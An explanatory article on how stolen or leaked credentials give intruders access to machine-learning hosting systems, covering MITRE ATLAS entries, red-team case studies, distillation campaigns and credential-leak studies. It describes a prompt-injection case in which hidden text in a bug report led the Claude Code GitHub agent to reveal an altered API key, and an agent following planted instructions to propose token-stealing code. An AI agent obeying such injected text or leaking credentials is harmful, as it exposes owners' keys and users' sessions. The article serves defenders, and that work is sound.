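# Valid-account abuse as a way into systems that host machine-learning models

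## What is a valid account, and which accounts guard a system that hosts models?

In valid-account abuse, an intruder enters a computer system through an existing account, using a working password, key or token. Security teams have dealt with it for decades in e-mail, banking and company networks. Intruders can also use it to enter model-hosting systems, meaning the servers, storage and accounts an organisation uses to train, store, publish or run a machine-learning model. Once inside, an intruder may run the owner's language models at the owner's expense, which is called LLMjacking. With other permissions, the intruder may copy the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in ordinary files) or alter what the owner publishes.

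A valid account here means an existing account that the system accepts as genuine, no matter who is using it. A credential is whatever proves the account's identity to the system. An intruder who steals the credential can do anything the account is permitted to do.

### The technique in MITRE's catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains two public catalogues of attack techniques: ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems. *ATLAS* (2020) lists Valid Accounts as AML.T0012 and defines it as the abuse of "credentials of existing accounts as a means of gaining Initial Access". It names two forms of credential: an individual user's username and password, and an API key that gives access to AI resources and services. MITRE created the entry in January 2022 and rates its maturity as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique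 in real incidents. The lower ratings are "Feasible" and "Demonstrated".

MITRE groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal, and lists AML.T0012 under two. Initial Access means getting a first foothold in the target system. Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions, and it applies here because a stolen credential may give the attacker, for example, write access to the models and data that a company uses in development or production.

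The ATLAS entry maps to technique T1078 in ATT&CK, MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017). The ATT&CK entry is older and lists two further tactics, Persistence (keeping access once inside) and Defense Evasion (avoiding notice). An intruder with a working login may need no malware, and if the account belonged to someone who has left the organisation, nobody is there to notice odd activity on it. Both goals can still matter when the target is a model, even though ATLAS doesn't list them. For example, a key that works until someone revokes it gives persistence without further effort.

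ATLAS lists the replay of stolen access tokens separately, as AML.T0091. For a defender, it overlaps with valid-account abuse, because a copied token and a copied key both let an attacker act through someone else's account.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A server decides on a request in two steps. It first authenticates the request, which establishes which account made it, and then checks authorization, which is what that account may do. Authorization usually depends on a role, a named set of permissions that an account can hold or take on. Server logs show which step failed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies the status codes for OAuth, a standard that gives one program limited access to a user's account at another service. The server returns 401 if the token has expired or been revoked, and 403 if the token is valid but has too few permissions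 for the request.

The same document defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If the token is genuine, unexpired and sufficient for the request, the server grants the request regardless of who sent it. A defender can examine other traces in the request, such as the network address and time of day, but these don't affect whether the token is valid.

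Cloud access keys are a partial exception. On Amazon Web Services, such a key consists of an identifier and a secret. A program uses the secret to sign each request but never transmits it, so someone who intercepts a request cannot read the secret from it. Someone who copies the secret from a configuration file, though, can sign requests exactly as the owner does, because the signature proves only that the sender has the secret. Preventing this requires a key that cannot be copied. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, requires people to sign in with a private key that cannot be exported from its device at the highest of its three assurance levels.

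### Kinds of credential

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It helps with only some kinds of credentials.

| Credential | What it is | How long it works | Can MFA protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person enters to sign in | Until someone changes it | Yes |
| Session cookie | A string that a website gives the browser after sign-in | Until logout or timeout, from hours to weeks | No; the MFA check is already over |
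| API key | A secret string that a program sends with each request | Usually until someone revokes it | No |
| Cloud access key | An identifier and a secret with which a program signs requests to a cloud provider | Until someone disables or deletes it | Only if the account's permissions demand a recent MFA check |
| Temporary credential | A key or token that expires by itself | Usually minutes or hours | Only at the moment of issue |
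| OAuth token | A token with which one program acts for a user at another service | Often about an hour for an access token, far longer for the refresh token that renews it | Only when the user signs in to grant access |
| Service account | An account that a program uses, with a key or a temporary credential | As long as the account and its credential exist | No; there is no person to answer the prompt |
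| Model-hub token | An API key for a service where people publish and download models | Usually until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date | No; MFA guards only the sign-in at which the owner creates it |

NIST forbids services from making users change passwords periodically, because people tend to respond with predictable variations of the old one. It requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise, so a stolen password can keep working for years if nobody notices the theft. MFA can still keep someone who has only that password out of the account.

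After sign-in, a session cookie keeps the person signed in, so a thief who copies the cookie gets a session that has already passed the MFA check. Time limits are the main protection. NIST recommends that a session end after 30 days at most at the lowest assurance level, and after 24 hours, or one hour of inactivity, where sign-in took two factors. At the highest level, it requires the session to end within 12 hours. Newer browser technology can tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie does not work on another.

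OAuth tokens are not bound by these limits. NIST warns that an access token and its refresh token may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left, so it forbids services to treat the token alone as a sign that the user is present. In Jones and Hardt's sample server response, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token. A thief who takes only the access token can use it for an hour, but one who also takes the refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens, in many set-ups until somebody revokes the grant.

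MFA is least applicable to the credentials that programs use. MITRE recommends MFA in ATT&CK for "all account types", which is sound advice for accounts that people sign in to, but an unattended program can't complete an MFA check. A cloud administrator can write permissions that refuse any request without a recent MFA check, so a user with an access key must first exchange it, together with a code, for a temporary credential. An engineer can do this, but an unattended service can't. For programs, short-lived credentials serve the purpose that MFA serves for people. A role's temporary credentials on Amazon Web Services last one hour by default, whereas an access key, an API key or a model-hub token is typically a long-lived credential, which works until someone revokes it.

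AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, also act through accounts. MITRE notes in ATLAS that agents commonly have more permissions than a standard user, so an agent's credential can give an attacker more access than the credential of the person who set up the agent.

### Five places where models live

Which of these credentials matters depends on where the model is hosted. The simplest case is the developer's own API. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on servers they control and sell inference, which means running a trained model to get an output. Their customers' staff sign in to a web console, with a password and MFA or through their employer's sign-in system, and create API keys there for their programs. Someone who steals a key can run inference at the customer's expense and, depending on the key's permissions, may also be able to open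 files the customer has uploaded. The key does not give access to the developer's weights, which are reached through the accounts of the developer's own staff and internal programs.

The cloud model services Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI let a customer call models from the same cloud account that holds its databases and web servers. Largely the same system of users, roles and service accounts guards them all, so a credential leaked from an unrelated application may also carry permission to run models. Bedrock accepts requests signed with an access key or a role's temporary credential, and Amazon has added API keys that work only for Bedrock. Azure OpenAI takes either an API key or a token from Microsoft's identity service. Vertex AI normally takes a short-lived OAuth token that Google issues to a user or a service account. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* page on cloud accounts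 describes hybrid accounts, which an organisation synchronises with its office directory. An attacker who steals an employee's password through a fake sign-in page may therefore gain access to the cloud as well.

An organisation that downloads open weights can run them on a self-hosted inference server, with software such as vLLM or Ollama. Programs send requests to the server's network address, where vLLM checks an API key only if the operator has set one and Ollama's local interface checks none. Administrators log in to the operating system with a password or a login key, and can then usually read the weights directly from the disk. Their accounts fall under MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) entry for local accounts, which covers accounts that an organisation configures on a single system for users, services, remote support or administration. MITRE points out that when people reuse a password,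 one local account may give access to a whole set of machines.

A model hub, such as the widely known Hugging Face, is a service where people publish and download models and datasets. A registry serves the same purpose inside one company. What someone can do with an access token for either depends mostly on the token's permissions. A read-only token lets its holder download private models, while one with write permission lets its holder replace a model that other people will later download and run. MITRE has this second kind of access in mind when it links AML.T0012 to higher privileges.

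Notebooks and training clusters are the least uniform of the five. A notebook is a web page, protected by a password or token, where a researcher writes code and runs it on a remote machine. That machine often has its own cloud role or service account, which it uses to fetch training data and save weights. Anyone who opens the notebook can run code with the machine's permissions, so a notebook login may give access to a much more powerful account. MITRE ATLAS lists notebooks, training pipelines, model registries, experiment trackers and vector databases as systems that intruders may move to once they are inside a network.

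### Newly registered accounts and services with no lock

Attackers can also reach the same models by establishing new accounts or by probing without a credential. MITRE recommends different defences for these routes in the ATLAS mitigation AML.M0019, which covers access to models in production. It recommends that operators authenticate callers and monitor their queries to counter the misuse of valid credentials. For accounts that attackers have newly established (technique AML.T0021), it recommends verifying identities before granting access. For probing by callers without a credential, it recommends requiring one.

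The largest known cases of the new-account route are distillation campaigns. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a normal method when the stronger model's owner agrees to it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. The laboratories bought access from proxy services, resellers that pass other people's requests through pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When someone opens an account to abuse it, there is no earlier owner to notice a strange bill or to protect by revoking the key.

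The campaigns grew during the year. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June 2026 letter from Anthropic to two US senators. In it, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June from almost 25,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories and attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges from May to July.

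The boundary is also less clear than the catalogues suggest. In that later publication, Anthropic says the proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often add API keys that they or others have stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Two requests from the same reseller, for the same customer and purpose, can therefore fall on different sides of the boundary. The workable test is whether the account belonged to somebody else before the attacker used it, in which case there is a victim to warn and a key to revoke.

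If an inference server requires no credential, anyone who finds its address can send it prompts, and the owner's logs will contain no account name to investigate. Some systems fall between open access and access through a valid account. A code repository at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, required a password, but its settings let anyone register for an account.

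## Why does this route need no machine-learning technique?

A server passes a prompt to the model only after checking who is asking and what they are allowed to do. Downloading the weights doesn't involve running the model at all, because the storage service just checks the account and sends a file. The model's design, training and resistance to manipulation don't affect these checks, so someone with a stolen storage key can download the weights even if the model was trained to refuse harmful requests.

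An intruder with a valid account needs only the skills of an ordinary credential thief. MITRE describes intruders collecting sensitive data from online storage and databases through the cloud provider's own interface, using cloud accounts that have too many permissions. Model weights are usually kept in the same kind of storage as a company's backups and spreadsheets, and an intruder can download them with the same kind of request.

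### How MITRE classifies the technique

In ATLAS, MITRE tags techniques with the kind of system they apply to: predictive AI (models that classify or score things), generative AI, agentic AI, or "Enterprise", which covers ordinary company computing. Valid Accounts has only the Enterprise tag, as do renting servers, searching a victim's website and sending a malicious link. Evasion, which means crafting an input that a model gets wrong, has the predictive AI tag.

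The Enterprise tag alone is weak evidence that this route needs no machine-learning technique. MITRE also gives the tag to reading conference papers about AI, and an attacker needs to know some machine learning to make use of those papers. The tag seems to indicate where a technique takes place more than how much the attacker must know.

MITRE matches 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS to a tactic in ATT&CK, its general catalogue. The two without a counterpart are AI Model Access, which means gaining a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on the model itself, for instance by training a substitute or crafting misleading inputs. Valid Accounts belongs to neither. An attacker can complete many steps before using either tactic, as an exercise at Microsoft shows.

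### The Microsoft exercise, step by step

A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. In 2020 Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud. MITRE records the exercise in eight steps as case study AML.CS0010.

| Step | What the team did | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance |
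| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access |
| 3 | Found the model file and the training data it needed | Collection |
| 4 | Took both out "via traditional means" | Exfiltration |
| 5 | Crafted misleading inputs offline, using the stolen model and data | AI Attack Staging |
| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed API | AI Model Access |
| 7 | Tested the inputs on the live model | AI Attack Staging |
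| 8 | Replayed the inputs that worked and achieved its goal | Impact |

By the end of step 4, the team had the model and its training data, and it had used only methods that someone stealing payroll records would use. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service that wanted only the model could have stopped there.

The team went on because it wanted to disrupt the service. To do that, it used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that lead a model to a wrong answer. Having the file made this much easier, because the team could run the model on its own machines as often as it liked, measure how each change to an input shifted the output, and keep adjusting until the model failed. None of these trials reached the live service, so its operators had nothing to notice until step 7, when the team already had inputs that worked on a copy.

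The exercise shows that an attack can run in this order, but it is weak evidence of how hard an outsider would find steps 2 and 3. MITRE describes each step in one sentence and cites no published report. It does not say how the team got the account, which permissions the account had, or whether anyone at Microsoft noticed. A red team also knows its employer's network better than most outsiders do.

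### When the account gives only queries

A second exercise from 2020 (case study AML.CS0012) also began with a valid account but went very differently. MITRE's AI red team attacked a commercial face identification service, which matches a face in a camera image to a list of known people. The team wanted a targeted error, meaning a wrong answer it had chosen in advance. The account gave the team access to the service and its API, so it could submit images and read the answers, but it never had the model file.

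This team therefore had to build what Microsoft's team had copied. It queried the API to work out which people the model could recognise, then collected similar face data from open sources and trained a substitute model on that data. It used the substitute to design a visual pattern through expectation over transformation, a method that optimises a pattern to work on average across many random changes in angle, size and lighting. The team printed the pattern, placed it in front of the camera and got the misidentification it wanted.

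Nearly all of this work needed machine-learning skill. It also carried the risk that a pattern which fooled the substitute model would not fool the real one, because the two were trained on different data. Microsoft's team had largely avoided this risk, since someone with the real model file can test the pattern in advance.

Both teams passed the access check without any machine learning. The work they had to do afterwards depended on the account's permissions. For a defender, the difference between an account that can query a model and one that can read its files is larger than it looks in a list of permissions, because an intruder who can only query the model still has a research project to carry out.

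### Copying a file or rebuilding a model

A thief who downloads a model's weights has the exact model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 19 minutes at full speed. The cloud provider normally bills the account's owner for the transfer.

Models can also be copied in bulk. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. According to MITRE's case study, they downloaded several terabytes from these registries without logging in and found 1,453 different AI models inside. An intruder with a login would copy models in the same way.

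Rebuilding a model from its answers takes more work, though small models can be easy to copy. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's e-mail filter left its scores in message headers. They sent many e-mails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a simple neural network to imitate it. In 2020, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did the same to machine translation services from Google, Microsoft and Systran. The group read published papers to learn which data and designs the services used, and gathered similar ones. It then sent sentences to the services and trained its own model on the answers. MITRE rates the copy's quality as close to that of the commercial systems.

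These copies imitate a model's behaviour but do not contain its weights, which are harder still to recover through queries. The best-known result for commercial language models is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They recovered one layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next word. A model scores tens of thousands of words but computes all the scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so enough answers reveal the length of that list and then the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates. The queries cost under $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and the researchers estimated a cost of under $2,000 for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack recovered no other layer, and OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to hinder it.

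None of the 68 case studies in ATLAS describes anyone recovering a large language model's full weights through queries. Distillation has grown instead, as in the campaigns against Anthropic's Claude. According to MITRE's case study, the first three laboratories that Anthropic accused generated large sets of prompts to draw out particular abilities, such as tool use and coding, then trained their own models on the responses. MITRE says this cost a fraction of what it would have cost to develop those abilities independently, but gives no figure.

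So distillation can be useful to an organisation that already trains large models. An intruder without that expertise gets little from a model's answers, but can run a copied weights file on rented hardware with free software.

### How often the case studies involve an account

The July 2026 release of ATLAS lists Valid Accounts as a step in nine of its 68 case studies. Six of the nine are exercises (demonstrations by researchers or red teams), and three are incidents with real attackers.

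| Case study | Type | What the account or credential was | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure service (CS0010) | Exercise | An account on the company's network | Initial Access |
| Face identification service (CS0012) | Exercise | An account with access to the service's API | Initial Access |
| Google Colab (CS0018) | Exercise | A Google Drive that its owner connected to a malicious notebook | Initial Access |
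| LLMjacking (CS0030) | Incident | Cloud credentials that intruders found on servers they had already entered | Privilege Escalation |
| Slack AI (CS0035) | Exercise | An ordinary user account that the researcher created | Initial Access |
| Desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot (CS0036) | Exercise | Access to the victim's computer | Initial Access |
| LAMEHUG malware (CS0044) | Incident | A government e-mail account | Initial Access |
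| OpenClaw, a personal AI agent (CS0050) | Exercise | A stolen token for the agent's control interface | Privilege Escalation |
| Storm-2139 (CS0057) | Incident | Customers' credentials for AI services, exposed in public sources | Initial Access |

The count of nine includes some cases that fit poorly. Only one of the three incidents began with attackers using a valid account to enter an AI service. Those attackers were Storm-2139, a group that sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. In the LLMjacking case, the attackers first exploited a flaw in web software and found the cloud credentials afterwards. In the LAMEHUG case, Russian state hackers used a stolen email account to send malware to Ukrainian targets. The malware called a language model for its commands, but the stolen account was unrelated to that model. The Slack exercise hardly fits MITRE's definition, which requires an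 existing account, because the researcher created a new one.

In other respects nine is too low. Fourteen case studies contain a step under the tactic Credential Access, which covers the theft of passwords, keys and tokens, but only four of them also list Valid Accounts. In some of the other ten, someone only found a key or showed that it could be taken. But in July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious code into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, using a GitHub token that had too many permissions. The token was a working credential, yet MITRE files the steps under unsecured credentials and supply-chain compromise rather than Valid Accounts. The open registration at Clearview AI counts as a newly established account, although the researcher who got in that way then found working keys to the company's cloud storage.

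These figures do not measure how often attacks happen. ATLAS includes only attacks that somebody found, described and thought worth recording, and most of those people are researchers. Of the first 50 case studies, 35 are exercises and 15 are incidents. Researchers tend to publish new techniques, and using a stolen password is an old one. A company that loses a model through an employee's login may also report it as an ordinary breach, or not at all. Valid accounts are therefore probably underrepresented, but the catalogue cannot show by how much, or whether they are the most common way into model-hosting systems.

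The argument about access, however, depends on how servers check requests, not on a rate. The Microsoft exercise is a worked example.

### Where machine-learning skill still matters

A more serious objection is that some of what an intruder may want to do after getting in does require machine learning. Microsoft's team needed it to disrupt the service. An intruder who wants a model to behave normally except on certain inputs has to know how to retrain or edit it, and how to test that the change went unnoticed. Stolen training data are of limited use to someone who can't train a model.

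An attacker with a valid account needs no machine learning to get in, or to cause the harms that the account owner's permissions directly allow: copying the weights, running the model at the owner's expense, reading stored conversations, and deleting files. The attacker does need it for most attacks that change or deceive the model in a controlled way.

Such attacks also take less skill than they used to, because researchers publish their tools. In a 2023 exercise, a security researcher set up an organisation page on the model hub Hugging Face under a real company's name. Employees joined it and uploaded their private models, which gave the researcher full control over the models. According to MITRE, the researcher also showed that a free editing tool, based on difficult research someone else had already done, could plant false facts in Llama 2, an open language model.

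### What is particular to AI

Valid-account abuse is an ordinary way into a system, but it deserves separate treatment for AI mainly because of the value of what the account can reach. The results of a developer's spending on computing, data and staff end up in a set of files that one account may be able to read. Few other companies keep so much of their worth in a form that is so easy to copy.

A copied model also keeps its value after the theft. A bank that finds a stolen password can lock the account and reverse some of the payments, but revoking a stolen key only stops new requests, and the copied weights still work for as long as anyone keeps them. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the copy, and whoever holds it can retrain it to remove its refusals. If the developer still runs the same model as a service, attackers can also practise on the copy, as Microsoft's red team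 did.

Making a model resist manipulation protects it against people who can only send it prompts, but offers almost no protection against someone whose valid account can read its files. In its notes on the Clearview AI case, MITRE recommends that any attempt to secure a machine-learning system build on ordinary security practice: least privilege (giving each account only the permissions its task needs), multi-factor authentication, and monitoring.

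## How do working credentials leak?

A credential can leak without a break-in. A program needs its key every time it runs, usually with nobody there to type it in, so the developer has to store the key somewhere. The easiest place is a file next to the code, and the key can leak when that file ends up on a public website, on a customer's phone or in a packaged copy of the software.

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format, so anyone can search large amounts of text for them. But a match may be a made-up example from a manual, or a key that its owner revoked years ago. A key is live if its provider still accepts it. Researchers test for this in different ways, and some don't test at all.

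### Public code and its history

GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing code. Developers save their changes as commits, and the underlying software, Git, keeps every commit. Deleting a key from the code therefore removes it only from the current version, and anyone can still open the earlier one. Other users may also have made their own copies of the project, called forks, that still contain the key.

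The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding and managing leaked credentials. It scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new credentials, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.28 million of these, including 113,000 DeepSeek keys, were for AI services, a rise of 81%.

This count can include keys that don't work, because GitGuardian tests validity only for patterns that often produce false alarms and includes other strings without further checks if their format is distinctive enough. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the company's previous yearly count, 23.8 million for 2024, is a vendor's measurement and not a census, because it depends on which formats the detectors cover and how they treat duplicates. The growth rate also depends on such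 choices. The rise is about a fifth when measured against the 23.8 million first published, but GitGuardian has since recounted earlier years with a stricter filter, and a rise of 34% implies a new figure of about 21.4 million for 2024.

A search of fewer organizations can be more thorough. The *Exposure Report*, published in late 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except for the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz searched old commits, deleted forks, automation logs and shared snippets, including the personal projects of people who seemed to work for these companies. It reported verified leaks at 65% of the companies. One had a leak even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models.

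Notebooks can also leak keys because they store code together with its output. If a researcher prints a key to check a setting, the key stays in the file even after they delete the line that printed it. Wiz found keys belonging to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, in notebooks as well as in ordinary code and settings files.

Private projects hold even more credentials, because people are less careful where they expect no outsiders. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. 28% of the leaks it recorded among its customers were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste keys while fixing something urgent. An intruder who gets into one such system can collect credentials for many others. In October 2025, a group calling itself Crimson Collective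 copied 570 gigabytes from a code server used by Red Hat's consulting business, including clients' keys and passwords.

### Keys inside web and mobile apps

A web page's code runs in the visitor's browser, so every visitor receives any key it contains. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for such keys, using a September 2025 archive that records everything a browser loads with a page. They are university researchers with no scanning product to sell. They found 1,748 working credentials for the 14 services they tested, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 websites.

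Many of the developers had tried to protect the key by keeping it in a separate settings file on the server and writing only the name of the setting into their code. Before publication, however, a build tool combines the scripts into one compact file for the browser, and if it is misconfigured, it replaces the name with the key itself. The key then appears in the published page but not in the source code, so a scan of the source code misses it. At least 62% of the exposures in JavaScript, the language of most web page code, were in files that such tools had produced.

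Scripts from other companies cause some of the remaining leaks. Demir and colleagues found 24% of the OpenAI keys in material that the page loaded from elsewhere, the highest share for any service. When they wrote to the owners, 40 explained what had gone wrong. Some said their key was safe to publish because it could only read public data, but several of them learned in the exchange that it could do far more. One developer had scrambled the key to hide it from scanners, which doesn't stop a person who examines the page.

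Mobile apps have the same weakness, since anyone who installs an app can take its files apart. *LM-Scout* (2025) describes an automated tool that tests whether outsiders can access the language models behind Android apps. It gained access through all 22 keyboard apps in the sample that used a software kit called Tappa, because each contained the key. The developers had copied Tappa's sample code, which includes the key, and didn't realise that the key gave access to a language model. In another case, the only method in the provider's documentation was to write the key into the code. Developers have little reason to look for a safer method if the official example works.

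The safer method is to send the app's requests through a server that the developer controls, which adds the key. The developer then has to run and pay for another server, and one company told Demir and colleagues that it had decided against this because of the cost.

### Web crawls and trained models

Web archives can store credentials that were left in web pages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025), from Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, describes a search of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that many developers use to train language models. Its 2.67 billion pages contained 11,908 different live credentials. These appeared on 2.76 million pages because website builders reuse keys, and one key for a mapping service appeared 57,029 times.

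The title overstates the finding, because Leon scanned a public collection rather than DeepSeek's own training files, and a developer may filter the pages before training. Demir and colleagues add that the archive holds only the first response from each website, so the count misses most keys that load later. They also point out that the count includes keys that their owners meant to be public.

A model may also memorise some of the keys in its training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that three commercial or open models produced strings in the format of DeepSeek and Google keys. Each string also appeared publicly on GitHub, which suggests that the strings were real leaked keys and that the models had not invented them. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys were live. Someone looking for keys could have found these on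 GitHub anyway.

### Container images

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and companies widely use images to deploy models. An image consists of layers. If one layer adds a settings file containing a key and a later layer deletes the file, the earlier layer still contains it.

GitGuardian searched for self-hosted code servers and image registries left open to the internet. It found 80,000 credentials in them, about 10,000 of which still worked. The code servers contained 57,000 and the images 23,000, but 15% of the credentials in images still worked, compared with 12% of those on code servers. For cloud credentials, the shares were 60% in images and 47% on code servers. An image is usually closer to the running service than draft code is, so its keys are more likely to be in use.

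### Malware and compromised packages

Infostealers are malware that copies credentials stored on a person's computer, such as passwords saved in the browser, session cookies, and files containing keys. The computer has to keep these in a form it can use, so malware running with the person's permissions can generally read them too. Scans of public code or web pages can't measure this kind of theft, because the thief doesn't need to publish anything.

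In late 2025 the attackers behind Shai-Hulud 2 inserted malicious code into packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript components that developers routinely install. The code searched each machine for credentials as soon as the installation ran. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data the attack left behind, which came from 6,943 machines, and found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and the caches of programming tools.

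Of these machines, 41% were personal computers and 59% were build servers, which test and publish software automatically and hold keys that a whole team shares. A single compromised package can therefore expose an organisation whose developers never published a key.

### The configuration files of AI agents

An agent that reads a company's database, searches the web and sends messages needs a credential for each service. Many agents connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024, and users usually list the services in a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer such services to agents. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Popular setup guides often tell users to put the key directly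 in the configuration file, which people then publish with the rest of their project. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked at the time.

Agents also use skills, small packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 leaked credentials. In 107 of these, the developer had left a credential in the published files. A more common fault, found in 352 skills, was code that prints credentials or similar data for debugging. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent reads the printed text as part of its conversation and can repeat the credential to anyone who asks, or to an attacker who has hidden instructions in a web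 page.

The researchers ran the skills with fake credentials. They found 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, meaning that a credential could leak during normal use, not that they found live keys in that share of skills. They also judged 83 of the 520 skills to be malicious. One posed as a trading tool and installed software that showed a fake password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys.

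Attackers also target services that store keys for many users. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to credentials in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised users to replace theirs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the disclosure does not establish how many credentials the intruder copied or used.

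### The Claude Code action

An agent can also leak a key while it works. In June 2026, Microsoft described such a flaw in a GitHub add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Microsoft, 2026). MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as AML.CS0067.

The add-on, called an action, runs the agent on a GitHub project. When someone reports a bug or proposes a change, GitHub starts a temporary machine on which Claude reads the text and responds, for example with a code review. The machine holds the project owner's Anthropic API key, which Claude needs to run, and may hold other credentials.

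In a public project, a stranger can write the bug report. Claude receives the stranger's text along with the owner's instructions and may follow commands hidden in that text, an attack called prompt injection. The stranger can put the commands in a part of the report that GitHub doesn't display but does pass to the model.

Anthropic had prepared for some of this. In projects open to strangers, the action ran Claude's system commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with the keys removed. But Claude's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, where the key was still present. The tool could open a system file that lists the program's settings, including the key.

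Microsoft tested this in a laboratory by presenting the request as a compliance review, and got Claude to return the key in a slightly altered form. Claude is likely to refuse to print an obvious key, and GitHub automatically blanks out strings in known key formats, but the alteration got past both protections. Depending on how the owner had set up the action, an attacker could then have collected the key from a public comment, a log or a web request.

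Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic's fix, released on 5 May, makes the file-reading tool refuse to read the sensitive system files. This closes the route that Microsoft found, but the key still has to be on the machine where Claude reads strangers' text. Microsoft advises that no such set-up should combine untrusted text, access to credentials and a way to change things or send data out.

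Microsoft does not report that anyone stole a real key this way. Its researchers began looking because they saw people planting hidden instructions in public projects that used AI tools from several vendors. In one attempt, an agent followed the instructions and proposed a change that would have stolen session tokens from visitors to a documentation website.

### How each study decided that a key was live

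| Study | Where it looked | Test for a live key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits, 2025 | None for distinctive formats; a validity check for error-prone ones | 28.65 million credentials, live or not |
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on GitHub | Checked that the credential worked when found | 2,117 live of 24,008 |
| Wiz | GitHub material linked to leading AI companies | "Verified", with no description of the test | Leaks at 65% of companies |
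| Leon | 2.67 billion archived web pages | The key logged in to its service | 11,908 live |
| Demir and colleagues | About 10 million websites as a browser loads them | The service accepted a harmless request | 1,748 live of about 2 million candidates |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | None on real keys; fake ones in a sandbox | 107 skills with a credential in their files |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the candidate credentials that Demir and colleagues collected worked when tested, mainly because GitHub tokens look like many harmless strings on web pages. OpenAI's key format is more distinctive, and 181 of 1,037 candidates worked. Most of the others appear to have been real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced.

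A successful test proves only that the service accepts the key, which may have few permissions or belong to an empty test account. An untested key may also be dangerous. GitGuardian cannot test about 1.3 million of the credentials it has found, and it rates 17,000 of those as critical.

### How soon someone tries a leaked key

Researchers study leaked keys by planting some and watching for their use. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in early 2025 at Entro, a company that sells protection for such credentials. Entro's team posted working Amazon keys with tightly limited permissions on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. Those who used the keys checked the account's spending and which AI models it offered, then made hundreds of attempts to run models, which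 the permissions blocked.

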